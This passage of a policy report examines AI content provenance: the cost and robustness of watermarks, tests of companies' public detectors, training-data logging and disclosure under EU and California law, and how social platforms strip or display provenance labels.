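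Marking text adds very little to computing costs. Anthropic reports that it uses no extra tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, and has a negligible effect on speed. Puccetti found that its computing costs were limited compared with those of generation. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for images, where even a very small cost per image adds up. By October 2026 more than 180 billion images and videos had a SynthID watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). At a hypothetical cost of a hundredth of a cent each, marking them would have cost $18 million.

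Watermarking doesn't appear to reduce text quality. Google DeepMind watermarked some of the answers in its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side didn't see a significant difference either. Mistral also found no significant loss of quality. The developers ran all these tests themselves, though the DeepMind results appeared in *Nature*.

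A model with one fixed key can lose variety, because it tends to answer a repeated question the same way. Mistral's system keeps several sets of keys and picks one at random for each request. An optional setting adds further variety but makes detection slightly weaker.

Running a public verification tool costs money for as long as the marks exist. Rijo reports that people make a million SynthID checks a day, and that Google's portal has daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Google hasn't published what the service costs. The number of marked images and videos rose from over 100 billion in May to over 180 billion in October, or very roughly half a billion a day. People therefore make about one check for every 500 items that Google and its partners mark. By the reasoning about three-stage chains, the next dollar would probably do more good spent on getting people to read the marks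 than on marking more pictures.

A developer could also keep a copy or fingerprint of everything its system generates and check suspicious items against that store. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions* proposes making the output of free chatbots searchable, and argues that storage would add no burden because companies already keep conversations. That is plausible for text, and even for images, 100-byte fingerprints of 180 billion items would fill only 18 terabytes, about the capacity of one large hard drive. Privacy is the bigger problem. The memo concedes that somebody reading the answers might work out who asked the questions. A closed store that returns only "match" or "no match" would reduce that risk, though the developer would still have a permanent record of what its users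 made.

The last cost is commercial. In 2023 OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30% said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, concluded that watermarking put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, but the worry about losing users helps to explain why companies didn't mark text voluntarily. Requiring all large developers to mark text removes most of the disadvantage, but a company still faces it if it marks text in more places than the law requires. Anthropic marks text worldwide, for example, while OpenAI does so by default only in the EU.

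### Testing the public tools

In August 2026, days after new duties took effect in California and the EU, Indicator, a publication about online deception, and the human-rights group WITNESS looked for the public detectors that AI companies now had to offer. They chose 13 companies whose estimated traffic exceeded California's threshold of a million monthly users, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. They left out Anthropic because its models don't make photorealistic images or videos.

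Seven of the 13 companies had no dedicated public detector that the team could find, which Indicator described as an apparent breach of current law. The team then ran 243 tests, including some on images made with the same companies' generators. Only one detector recognised all of its own company's images. The others missed some of theirs, which is the type of mistake that matters most here.

A detector counted as a failure if it missed even once, so the result doesn't show that the other five are useless. If the tests were spread evenly, each of the six detectors faced about 40. A detector that recognises 95% of its company's images would get through 40 without a miss only 13% of the time. It is more serious that seven companies had no detector, because outsiders can't read a company's watermark without one. Some of the seven may have released one since.

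A Reuters analysis from July, cited by the association of European public broadcasters (EBU, 2026), also found that Meta's new detector failed to identify some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the signal may not survive heavy cropping. News sites and social networks often crop pictures, so a detector that fails on cropped copies will miss many of the fakes that people want to check.

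Indicator's method requires no secret key or help from the companies. A regulator could repeat it every few months, add genuine photographs to measure false alarms, and publish each detector's rates of missed detections and false alarms. Outsiders could then judge detectors they now have to take on trust. The tests would require some staff time and a few subscriptions.

### Marks that only their maker can read

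A fact-checker who doesn't know which generator made a picture might have to upload it to a dozen websites, but in a growing number of cases one is now enough. OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. The portal that Kohli announced in October reads marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Support for Apple is on the way, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

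Meta uses the shared C2PA format for metadata but has its own watermark, Content Seal.

| Company | Invisible mark in images | What its public tool recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID marks in images, video and audio from four companies |
| OpenAI | SynthID | Images, audio and PDFs from OpenAI only |
| Meta | Content Seal | Images, video and audio from Meta only |
| ByteDance | Its own watermark | Images and video from TikTok and its sister apps |
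| Anthropic | None; signed metadata only | Files from Claude, but not text |

For text, by contrast, developers are adopting separate systems. Anthropic uses a version of Google's text method but with its own key, so Google's detector couldn't recognise Claude's writing, and OpenAI and Mistral have each designed their own systems. Few people can use the detectors. OpenAI admits approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic's private preview is open to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and schools, and to some businesses that need to check their own output. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains that companies guard both detectors and keys because someone with unlimited access to a detector could learn how to remove or imitate the mark. OpenAI also worries about false accusations, and its *Our approach to EU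 text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarks and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". These are good reasons not to put a text detector on the open web, but newspapers and courts still need a way to have text checked.

Puccetti proposes a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, where anyone could submit a text. It would first look for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating developer's detector. The public could check texts in one place, and developers would not have to share their keys. In a less centralized version, several trusted third parties would run such services. Either version would make the EU's demand for interoperable marks achievable, but only if developers agree to take part.

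Adding detectors also adds false alarms. If a verifier consulted 20 detectors and each wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, about 18% of human texts would get at least one false match (1 − 0.99²⁰). If each wrongly flagged 0.1%, the share would fall to 2%. A shared verifier would therefore need a much stricter threshold than the one in OpenAI's published tests, and stricter thresholds miss more short passages. Mistral's figures suggest a stricter threshold is feasible. With a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its detector found 91 to 95% of marked passages of 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, before any editing.

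### People who choose unmarked models

A careful forger can avoid every mark described so far by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, without a watermark. No duty on the large companies will stop that. But many people who post fakes use whatever tool is convenient, as the McConnell picture illustrates, and marks make their fakes identifiable.

How much finding no mark should reassure a fact-checker depends on which tools forgers use. Suppose half of the suspicious pictures she checks are AI-made, 70% of those come from generators that add marks, and 80% of the marks are still readable. The check would find 56% of the fakes, and the chance that a picture with no readable mark is fake would be about 31%, down from 50% before the check. If all forgers had switched to models that don't add marks, the chance would stay at 50%. Nobody has good figures for the share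 of deceptive content that comes from each kind of model, and that share will change as forgers learn.

Fact-checkers have to rely on classifiers and traditional reporting to check unmarked pictures and videos. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia released a classifier for newsrooms that looks for statistical traces of AI generation in video. The EBU had mixed results with the demo.

### Models that leave the developer's control

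Developers of open-weight models object that they can't be responsible for what strangers do with a downloaded copy. Because users can leave out the marking step, researchers have tried training the model to favour a pattern that serves as the mark, so that this preference stays in the weights.

Such marks have to survive the changes that people routinely make to open models. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested existing marks against four of these changes and found that the marks were not durable. The changes were storing the weights with less precision, removing some of the weights, merging two models, and fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new material. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) offers a partial remedy for the weakening that fine-tuning causes. With its method, merging the fine-tuned model with another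 marked model restored some of what was lost, and the method did not harm the model's performance beforehand. The method addresses merging by ordinary users, and the paper doesn't show that a mark would withstand deliberate attempts to remove it.

The objection is right about later changes, but it doesn't excuse a developer from marking when it releases a model. The developer can turn marking on by default in the software it publishes, build the most durable mark it can into the weights, and publish the results of tests like those in the two papers. After that, the duty should move to whoever runs the model for others. A company that fine-tunes an open model and offers it to the public knows that the output is synthetic and can mark it, whatever the original developer did.

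## Asking AI developers to log what they crawl and train on

A developer could show whether the photographer's archive went into a model by keeping a crawl log and a training record and linking the two, so that someone could trace a web address to a named model. Marks on a generator's output don't provide this information. The EU and California already require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but the photographer can't look up her own pictures in them.

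### From one web address to one model

A complete record covers the fetch, the dataset and the training run. In this invented example, one of the photographer's pictures passes through all three.

```
FETCH
  address        example.com/senate/portrait-114.jpg
  time           2026-03-14 09:22 UTC
  crawler        ExampleBot 2.1
  robots.txt     copy 7c1e, read 2026-03-14 06:00, fetch allowed
  content hash   a91f

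DATASET VERSION   web-images-2026-04
  sources        ExampleBot fetches, January to March 2026
  filters        under 256 pixels; adult content; duplicates
  refusals       as read at fetch, not checked again
  licence        none
  frozen         2026-04-20
  contents       list of 6.1 billion hashes, including a91f

TRAINING RUN      ExampleImage 4
  datasets       web-images-2026-04; licensed-stock-12
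  started        2026-05-02
  weights hash   55d0
```

Suppose she posted her refusal on April 2. The crawler had followed the robots.txt it read in March, but the developer froze the dataset in April without checking again, then trained ExampleImage 4 on her picture. Proving this takes all three parts. The saved copy of robots.txt shows what her site allowed on the morning of the crawl, the list of hashes shows whether a filter removed the picture, and the run record shows which model was trained on it.

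Common Crawl already publishes much of what a crawl log would contain. Its public index lists each captured page's address, capture time, server response and a hash of the content. Common Crawl also archives the robots.txt files its crawler receives. The photographer can search the index for her own domain in a few minutes, but it doesn't show which developers downloaded her captured pages or whether their filters kept her pictures.

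An image log needs both an exact hash and a looser fingerprint that still matches resized copies. The dataset record should also include the reason for each filter. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that people build datasets through improvised, repeated decisions and later document them as a tidy sequence, which hides choices that others might have contested. Software that logs the work as it happens avoids much of this problem, and engineers can add a sentence of explanation when they change a filter.

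### The price of storage

If a developer's crawlers make ten billion fetches a month and each log entry takes up 300 bytes, each month's log fills 3 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing one month's log costs about $60 a month. If the developer deletes nothing, storage costs $4,680 over the first year.

The other parts of the record add little to the cost. A 100-byte image fingerprint for every fetch would add $20 a month, and a list of ten billion 32-byte hashes for one dataset version would add about $6 a month. If the crawlers visit 50 million websites and the average robots.txt file is 2 kilobytes, storing a copy of every file takes 100 gigabytes and costs $2 a month. The developer needs a new copy only when a file changes, because each log entry can point to the copy that applied.

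Even if these assumptions are too low by a factor of ten, storage is a trivial expense for a company that trains large models. But five engineers who spend a year connecting the crawler, the filtering software and the training system would cost $2 million at an assumed $400,000 each, more than 400 times the first year's storage. Adding these connections to an existing system will cost much more than building them into a new one.

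### Where the links are missing

A developer that buys or downloads a ready-made collection can record its name and version, but it may never receive the collector's crawl log, and the licence information that comes with the files is often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative's 2023 audit of more than 1,800 text datasets found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them and frequently gave the wrong one for the rest. Developers may also not know what data they have already used. The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013* (2025), advised its clients to begin with a full internal audit of the data behind every generative system they had developed or substantially modified since January 2022.

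Developers also build on other developers' models. The Polish project SpeakLeash built its Bielik model by training a model from Mistral further, and it published a summary of the data it had added. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) searched for such summaries and found none from Mistral. Someone who wants to know what Bielik learned from can therefore trace only the data SpeakLeash added. The lack of a Mistral summary isn't necessarily a breach of the EU's rules, which give developers until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

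Removing duplicates also breaks the chain. Suppose the photographer's portrait appears on her own site, which refuses AI crawlers, and on 11 news sites that don't. Software that removes duplicates keeps one copy. If it picks that copy at random and discards the other addresses, the record has a one in 12 chance of still mentioning her site. If it keeps a news site's copy, the developer's record won't show that her site refused AI crawlers. The developer can prevent this by keeping every address where the crawler found the item. The addresses are already in the crawl log, so this requires a small software change and almost no extra storage.

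Synthetic data, meaning text or pictures that an AI model produced for training, may have no web address. If a developer trains a new generator on pictures from an older one that was trained on the photographer's archive, her work has influenced the new model even though none of her files are in its dataset. The record for a synthetic item should name the model that produced it and link to that model's training record. If any record is missing, no one can follow the links back to the sources before it.

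### What the EU's summary contains

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must use. The duty began on August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

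The amount of detail depends on how the developer obtained the data.

| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" one and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether any exists and its type, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
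| The developer's own crawling | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it |

A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that trained on 40 public datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, since each would make up 2.5%. For crawled data, small companies may list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that crawled a million domains could list only 1,000 of them. A portfolio site could easily fall below either cut-off.

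Common Crawl's snapshots count as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on them must name Common Crawl but not the domains inside. The ranges for total size are also so wide that a model trained on 2 billion tokens of text falls in the same one as a model trained on 9 trillion.

The Commission says it deliberately left out individual works because the Act requires only a summary and developers have trade secrets to protect. It recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list and used its content for training. That would answer most of the photographer's question, but answering is voluntary. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works went into a model.

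### What California requires

California's AB 2013, passed in September 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law covers generative AI systems made available to the public since January 2022 and requires a "high-level summary" with 12 categories of information. These include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, how it cleaned the data and whether it used synthetic data.

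An earlier version of California's AB 2013 required "a description" of the datasets. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), industry groups objected that this would help competitors, and legislators replaced it with "a high-level summary" and let developers give numbers as broad ranges. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the statute doesn't define "high-level", provide a compliance mechanism or address trade secrets.

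The statute doesn't name an enforcement agency either. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to use California's general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under the same law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can't collect the penalties. A photographer would have to show that the gap in the summary, rather than the training itself, cost her money.

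### How much companies have published

By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four EU summaries from smaller or more open developers, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the four summaries, and a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, on 242 points. Each point tested whether one piece of information was present, clear or easy to use.

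| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data to train the model by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its EU summary, so the document may have scored low partly because it was judged against requirements it wasn't written to meet.

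The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, and nobody compared the answers with the underlying data. Bria did well partly because it used only licensed data, about which the form requires very little. One evaluator scored each document and the other checked the result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two matching independent scores. The comparison still undermines the claim that the form is too burdensome. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what small open-source teams have done. Although large laboratories have more datasets to describe, they also have many more staff to do the work.

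Enforcement began in late August, when the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that more than 30 AI companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published the form or hadn't answered its informal questions. Many developers had by then published only a brief summary or none at all. A company that ignores a second request risks a fine. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

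In California, the major companies have posted documents that disclose little. OpenAI's is short and lists broad types of source, such as public, partner and user data. Google's single statement covers its generative AI services from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledges that datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's the most detailed, with some information on how the company acquires and processes data, but found none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. The newsletter Model Republic was harsher, writing in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's document obviously failed to meet the spirit of the law.

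According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who reads one of these summaries may learn a dataset's source and when the data was collected, which gives her something to check. AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Orr's review in late October found disclosures under both laws vague. It cited Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in December 2025 ranked training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

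Government buyers get similar answers when they ask vendors directly. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) scores such answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. The lowest score goes to answers such as one vendor's claim that it had collected its proprietary data legally and exceeded industry best practice. The vendor of a writing tool got the top score for saying that it trains on a random sample of text from its free users, after removing identifying details. That answer is far more informative, but the buyer still has to trust that it is true.

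### Trade secrets and personal data

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California in December 2025 to stop AB 2013. In its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, it said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also argued that the law compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, as Brittain (2026) reported in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that the judge let xAI pursue the case but found its trade-secret claim too abstract. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28.

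Some training information has commercial value. A competitor could save months of work by learning the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources, the settings of its filters or the prompts it uses to produce synthetic data. But the photographer only wants to know whether a named crawler took a picture from her own website. Her server may have already logged the visit, so confirming it to her reveals almost nothing new. A tool that let anybody look up any address would reveal more, because a competitor could enter millions of addresses and work out the developer's sources. The developer can prevent this by requiring people to prove that they control a domain before they search for it, as search engines already do for website owners.

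Personal data is harder to deal with because web addresses often contain people's names, and an open lookup tool could confirm to a stranger that somebody once posted on a forum for a particular illness. Limiting searches to a site's owner reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the forum's owner isn't the person who posted. Keeping records for years also conflicts with requests to delete personal data. The developer could delete the page and its address and keep only the hash and the date of removal, though anyone who still has a copy of the page could match it to the hash. These problems justify restricting access to the log and setting a date for deleting old entries. Any argument they provide against keeping a log would apply even more strongly to keeping the scraped pages themselves.

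### The record as evidence in court

A developer's training records and published summaries can become evidence against it. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally ignore AB 2013, because the penalties are small and a full disclosure could expose it to copyright and privacy claims. A developer that published nothing about 20 models would owe at most $50,000 if a court counted one violation per model. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for a single work if the infringement was wilful.

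The authors' lawsuit, Bartz v. Anthropic, gives an idea of the sums involved. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, mostly from two collections. In July he allowed the authors to sue as a group over those two collections because their catalogues made it possible to identify the books. He refused to do so for a third collection, Books3, partly because its files had too little information to identify the books reliably. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

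In this case, good records made the claims possible, and poor ones protected the company from a further group claim. But the catalogues also limited what Anthropic paid. Removing duplicates and books that didn't qualify cut seven million files to fewer than half a million works, and without the lists the parties would have had to argue about the number. A developer that obtained its data lawfully gains more from keeping records, because it can use them to disprove a claim. But as long as courts don't hold gaps in the records against developers, one with something to hide is better off keeping few.

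Poor training records are expensive for people who sue AI developers. A US court allowed authors suing OpenAI in Tremblay v. OpenAI to inspect its training data, and OpenAI gave lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News two virtual machines on which to search it. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased the results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, and the lawyers said they could no longer use the recovered files to show where OpenAI had used the newspapers' articles to build its models. The lawyers didn't think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change they had requested.

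At an assumed $500 an hour, those 150 hours would cost $75,000, enough to store the ten-billion-entry log for more than a century. A photographer couldn't afford one such search. With linked records, the lawyers could have looked up the newspapers' domains and followed the hashes to the datasets and models.

Inspection can also miss works that a developer used. An inspector will probably search for exact strings of words, but Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced text even though none of its word sequences remained in their training data. A developer could remove exact matches, keep paraphrases or translations, and pass the inspection. Dataset records that list removals and rewriting would make this easier to discover.

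### What outsiders could check

Shen and colleagues distinguish documentation about data from access to the data, and work out which level each purpose requires. A creator who wants assurance about her copyright needs at least what they call membership access, meaning she can submit a document and learn whether the dataset includes it. The researchers found no current policy that requires this for personal information, and neither the EU's form nor AB 2013 provides it for creative work.

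| Arrangement | What the photographer can check | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Which large public datasets and major websites the developer named | That the list is true and complete, and whether her site is in the unlisted part |
| Lookup for owners | Whether the log and datasets include her site or pictures | That a "no" is correct |
| Regulator-only access | Whether the regulator announced a breach | That the regulator looked, and looked for material like hers |
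| Third-party audit | Whether the records passed stated tests | The auditor's independence, and anything the auditor didn't test |

Food labels show the risk of relying on published summaries alone. Shen and colleagues report that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is much harder to check than vitamin content because outsiders can't sample it.

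Full public access is the most open option, and a few developers provide it. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes the training data for its OLMo models, along with a tool that matches a model's output to passages in that data. Companies whose datasets include licensed or personal material usually can't publish them. For these companies, the most useful combination is a lookup tool for owners and an auditor who tests the tool's accuracy. The regulator also needs access, mainly so it can order a search when the auditor finds a problem.

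An auditor can test a crawl log without reading all of it, because websites keep logs of their own. Suppose volunteers supply records of genuine visits by a developer's crawler, and the auditor checks whether each visit also appears in the developer's log. If the developer left out a share f of its fetches at random, the chance that n such checks reveal at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

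If the log omitted 1% of fetches, 300 checks would find at least one omission about 95% of the time. The test is cheap enough to repeat every quarter. It would not find omissions the developer chose carefully, such as every visit to a pirate library, because the operators of those sites won't volunteer their logs. To find those, the auditor would need to compare the log with the crawler's network traffic or the developer's payments to data sellers.

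Creators can also test a dataset record without the developer's help by planting a canary, a unique item, on their pages and later checking whether a model has learned it. Shen and colleagues regard canaries as indisputable evidence of use, but they list as unsolved how to make the signal survive attempts to remove it from the data or the model, and how to make it strong enough to detect. A photographer with 300 pictures may leave too faint a trace in a model trained on billions. A picture agency could plant canaries across millions of files, and if a model reproduced one, that would contradict any record that left the agency out.

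## Asking platforms to read, keep and show provenance data

Most people see pictures and videos on platforms, which receive each file before resizing it for display. If a developer has marked an AI picture, the platform is therefore often the last party to hold the file with its metadata intact. A platform can read provenance data without keeping it or showing it to users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

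| Job | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Checking each upload for metadata and watermarks | Supporting several formats, and access to other companies' detectors |
| Keeping | Copying the record into every resized version and signing the change | A certificate, and extra data to store and send |
| Showing | Putting a label where viewers will see it | Screen space, and possibly fewer views |
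| Guessing | Running a classifier on files with no mark | Computing, wrong labels and appeals |

### Why uploading removes metadata

A professional camera records far more detail than a phone can display, so a platform makes smaller copies. Its software turns the file into pixels, shrinks and compresses them, and writes a new file. The original stores metadata separately from the pixels, and the new file will contain it only if the software is programmed to copy it. Allen, in *Preserving content provenance by integrating Content Credentials into Cloudflare Images*, gives the example of a Nikon photograph that a website shrinks from 8,256 × 5,504 pixels to 800 × 533, which leaves less than 1% of the pixels.

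After a picture is resized, copying its signed metadata isn't enough, because the camera's hash no longer matches. Cloudflare's software solves this by adding a second manifest, signed by Cloudflare, that records the resizing. Cloudflare had to get a certificate and join the trust list, but its customers only have to turn on a setting. According to Cloudflare's *preserve content credentials*, the default options with this setting keep Content Credentials and a copyright tag and discard all other metadata. That would include the ordinary metadata field that Meta's image generator uses to label a picture as AI-made.

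Platforms also have a good reason to delete some metadata, because it can reveal where somebody lives. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, cites a Twitter engineering post about compression that strips camera data and a forensic study of how Facebook removes data for privacy. But a platform can delete a location and keep the statement that an AI model made the picture. If its software can't remove part of a signed manifest, it could check the manifest, discard it and sign a short new one that records only the origin, much as newsrooms can already do to protect their sources. Viewers would then have to trust the platform's check.

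Few platforms read, keep and show provenance data. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to open, and the disclosure didn't mention AI.

Nearly a year later, for *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) downloaded their own test posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, though OpenAI's and Google's verification tools still recognised their own companies' files. Only TikTok consistently attached a record of its own AI label to the file.

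When somebody saves an AI video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform receives a file without metadata. To recognise such copies, TikTok (2025) announced an invisible watermark for videos made with its tools and for uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. TikTok said that only it could read the watermark, so the mark doesn't help other platforms. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* describes a more useful design, which links a watermark to the C2PA manifest so that anyone who finds the watermark can recover the manifest after a platform has removed it. Somebody must store the manifests, and the developer is the obvious choice because it creates them.

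No platform seems to have published what it costs to keep provenance data. Suppose a platform receives a billion pictures a month, makes six sizes of each and attaches a 10-kilobyte record to every copy. The records for one month's uploads would take up 60 terabytes and cost $1,200 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Sending them would probably cost more, since the record adds a tenth to the data sent each time someone views a 100-kilobyte picture. The platform could avoid most of the sending cost by providing the record only to viewers who ask for it.

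### Three tests of automatic labels

For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings.

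In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a newer test on September 21, after the EU's marking rules had begun to apply. They asked ten popular generators for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools made only one or the other. They posted the files from an empty account, uploading only the eight videos to YouTube, and looked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

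| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The two tests used different generators, and the second was small, so the table can't show how much YouTube or TikTok improved. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to be chance, although the mix of generators may explain part of it. In March, Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lacked only the will, and Instagram's improvement within six months supports his claim.

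### Whose fault a missing label is

A platform can read a mark only if the generator adds one. In March, Indicator noticed that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its meta.ai site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta did mark its pictures, but in a place most platforms didn't check.

IPTC used Indicator's results to work out which marks each platform read. Meta, OpenAI and Google all declared AI content with IPTC's Digital Source Type vocabulary. Meta put the declaration in ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest, each using a different version of the standard.

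| Platform | Meta's ordinary metadata | OpenAI's C2PA data | Google's C2PA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | For some images | No | No |
| LinkedIn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pinterest | Yes | Yes | No |

If Indicator posted similar numbers of files from each company, LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67% because each missed a different company's files and labelled those from the other two. A platform that could read everything that either of them could read would have labelled every file.

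IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of mark. This is the cheaper fix, because a developer changes its software once and every platform benefits. Platforms should still add support for reading both, since files made before the change will circulate for years.

In the September test, most of the missing labels were the platforms' fault. In 18 of the 23 unlabelled uploads, the platform received a file with a machine-readable mark and didn't label it. The other five were uploads of the two files from the generator Luma, the only files without such a mark. Six of the 18 came from Kling AI, a Chinese generator whose only machine-readable mark was in ordinary metadata. TikTok and YouTube have less excuse, because both say they read C2PA data. TikTok missed both of OpenAI's files, and YouTube missed OpenAI's video.

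Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of the unmarked Luma files, so they must have some other way of recognising AI content.

### Labels on posts that people share

Upload tests use files straight from the generator. To study ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 in late August by searching the four platforms for 15 words related to public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and five related to AI. Three of the researchers then checked a random 500 for deepfakes, which they defined, following EU guidance, as realistic artificial content that could pass for genuine.

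The posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had an AI label. With so few posts, the true rate for such content could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Posts from the AI-related searches had labels far more often, perhaps because creators who mention AI are also willing to declare it and less likely to remove marks.

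The researchers counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts that the researchers had classed as genuine or unclear. The researchers went over these posts at length and still couldn't find enough evidence that they were artificial. If the labels were right, the platforms had information that experts couldn't get from examining the posts.

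A label also has to be somewhere viewers will notice it. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, where few people will look, as did 18% on YouTube. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times, and people clicked or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, or roughly once for every 17,000 displays. The label should state whether AI made the whole picture or only altered it, because hardly anyone will open the record behind it. The record is still worth keeping because journalists and fact-checkers will open it.

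### Guessing when there is no mark

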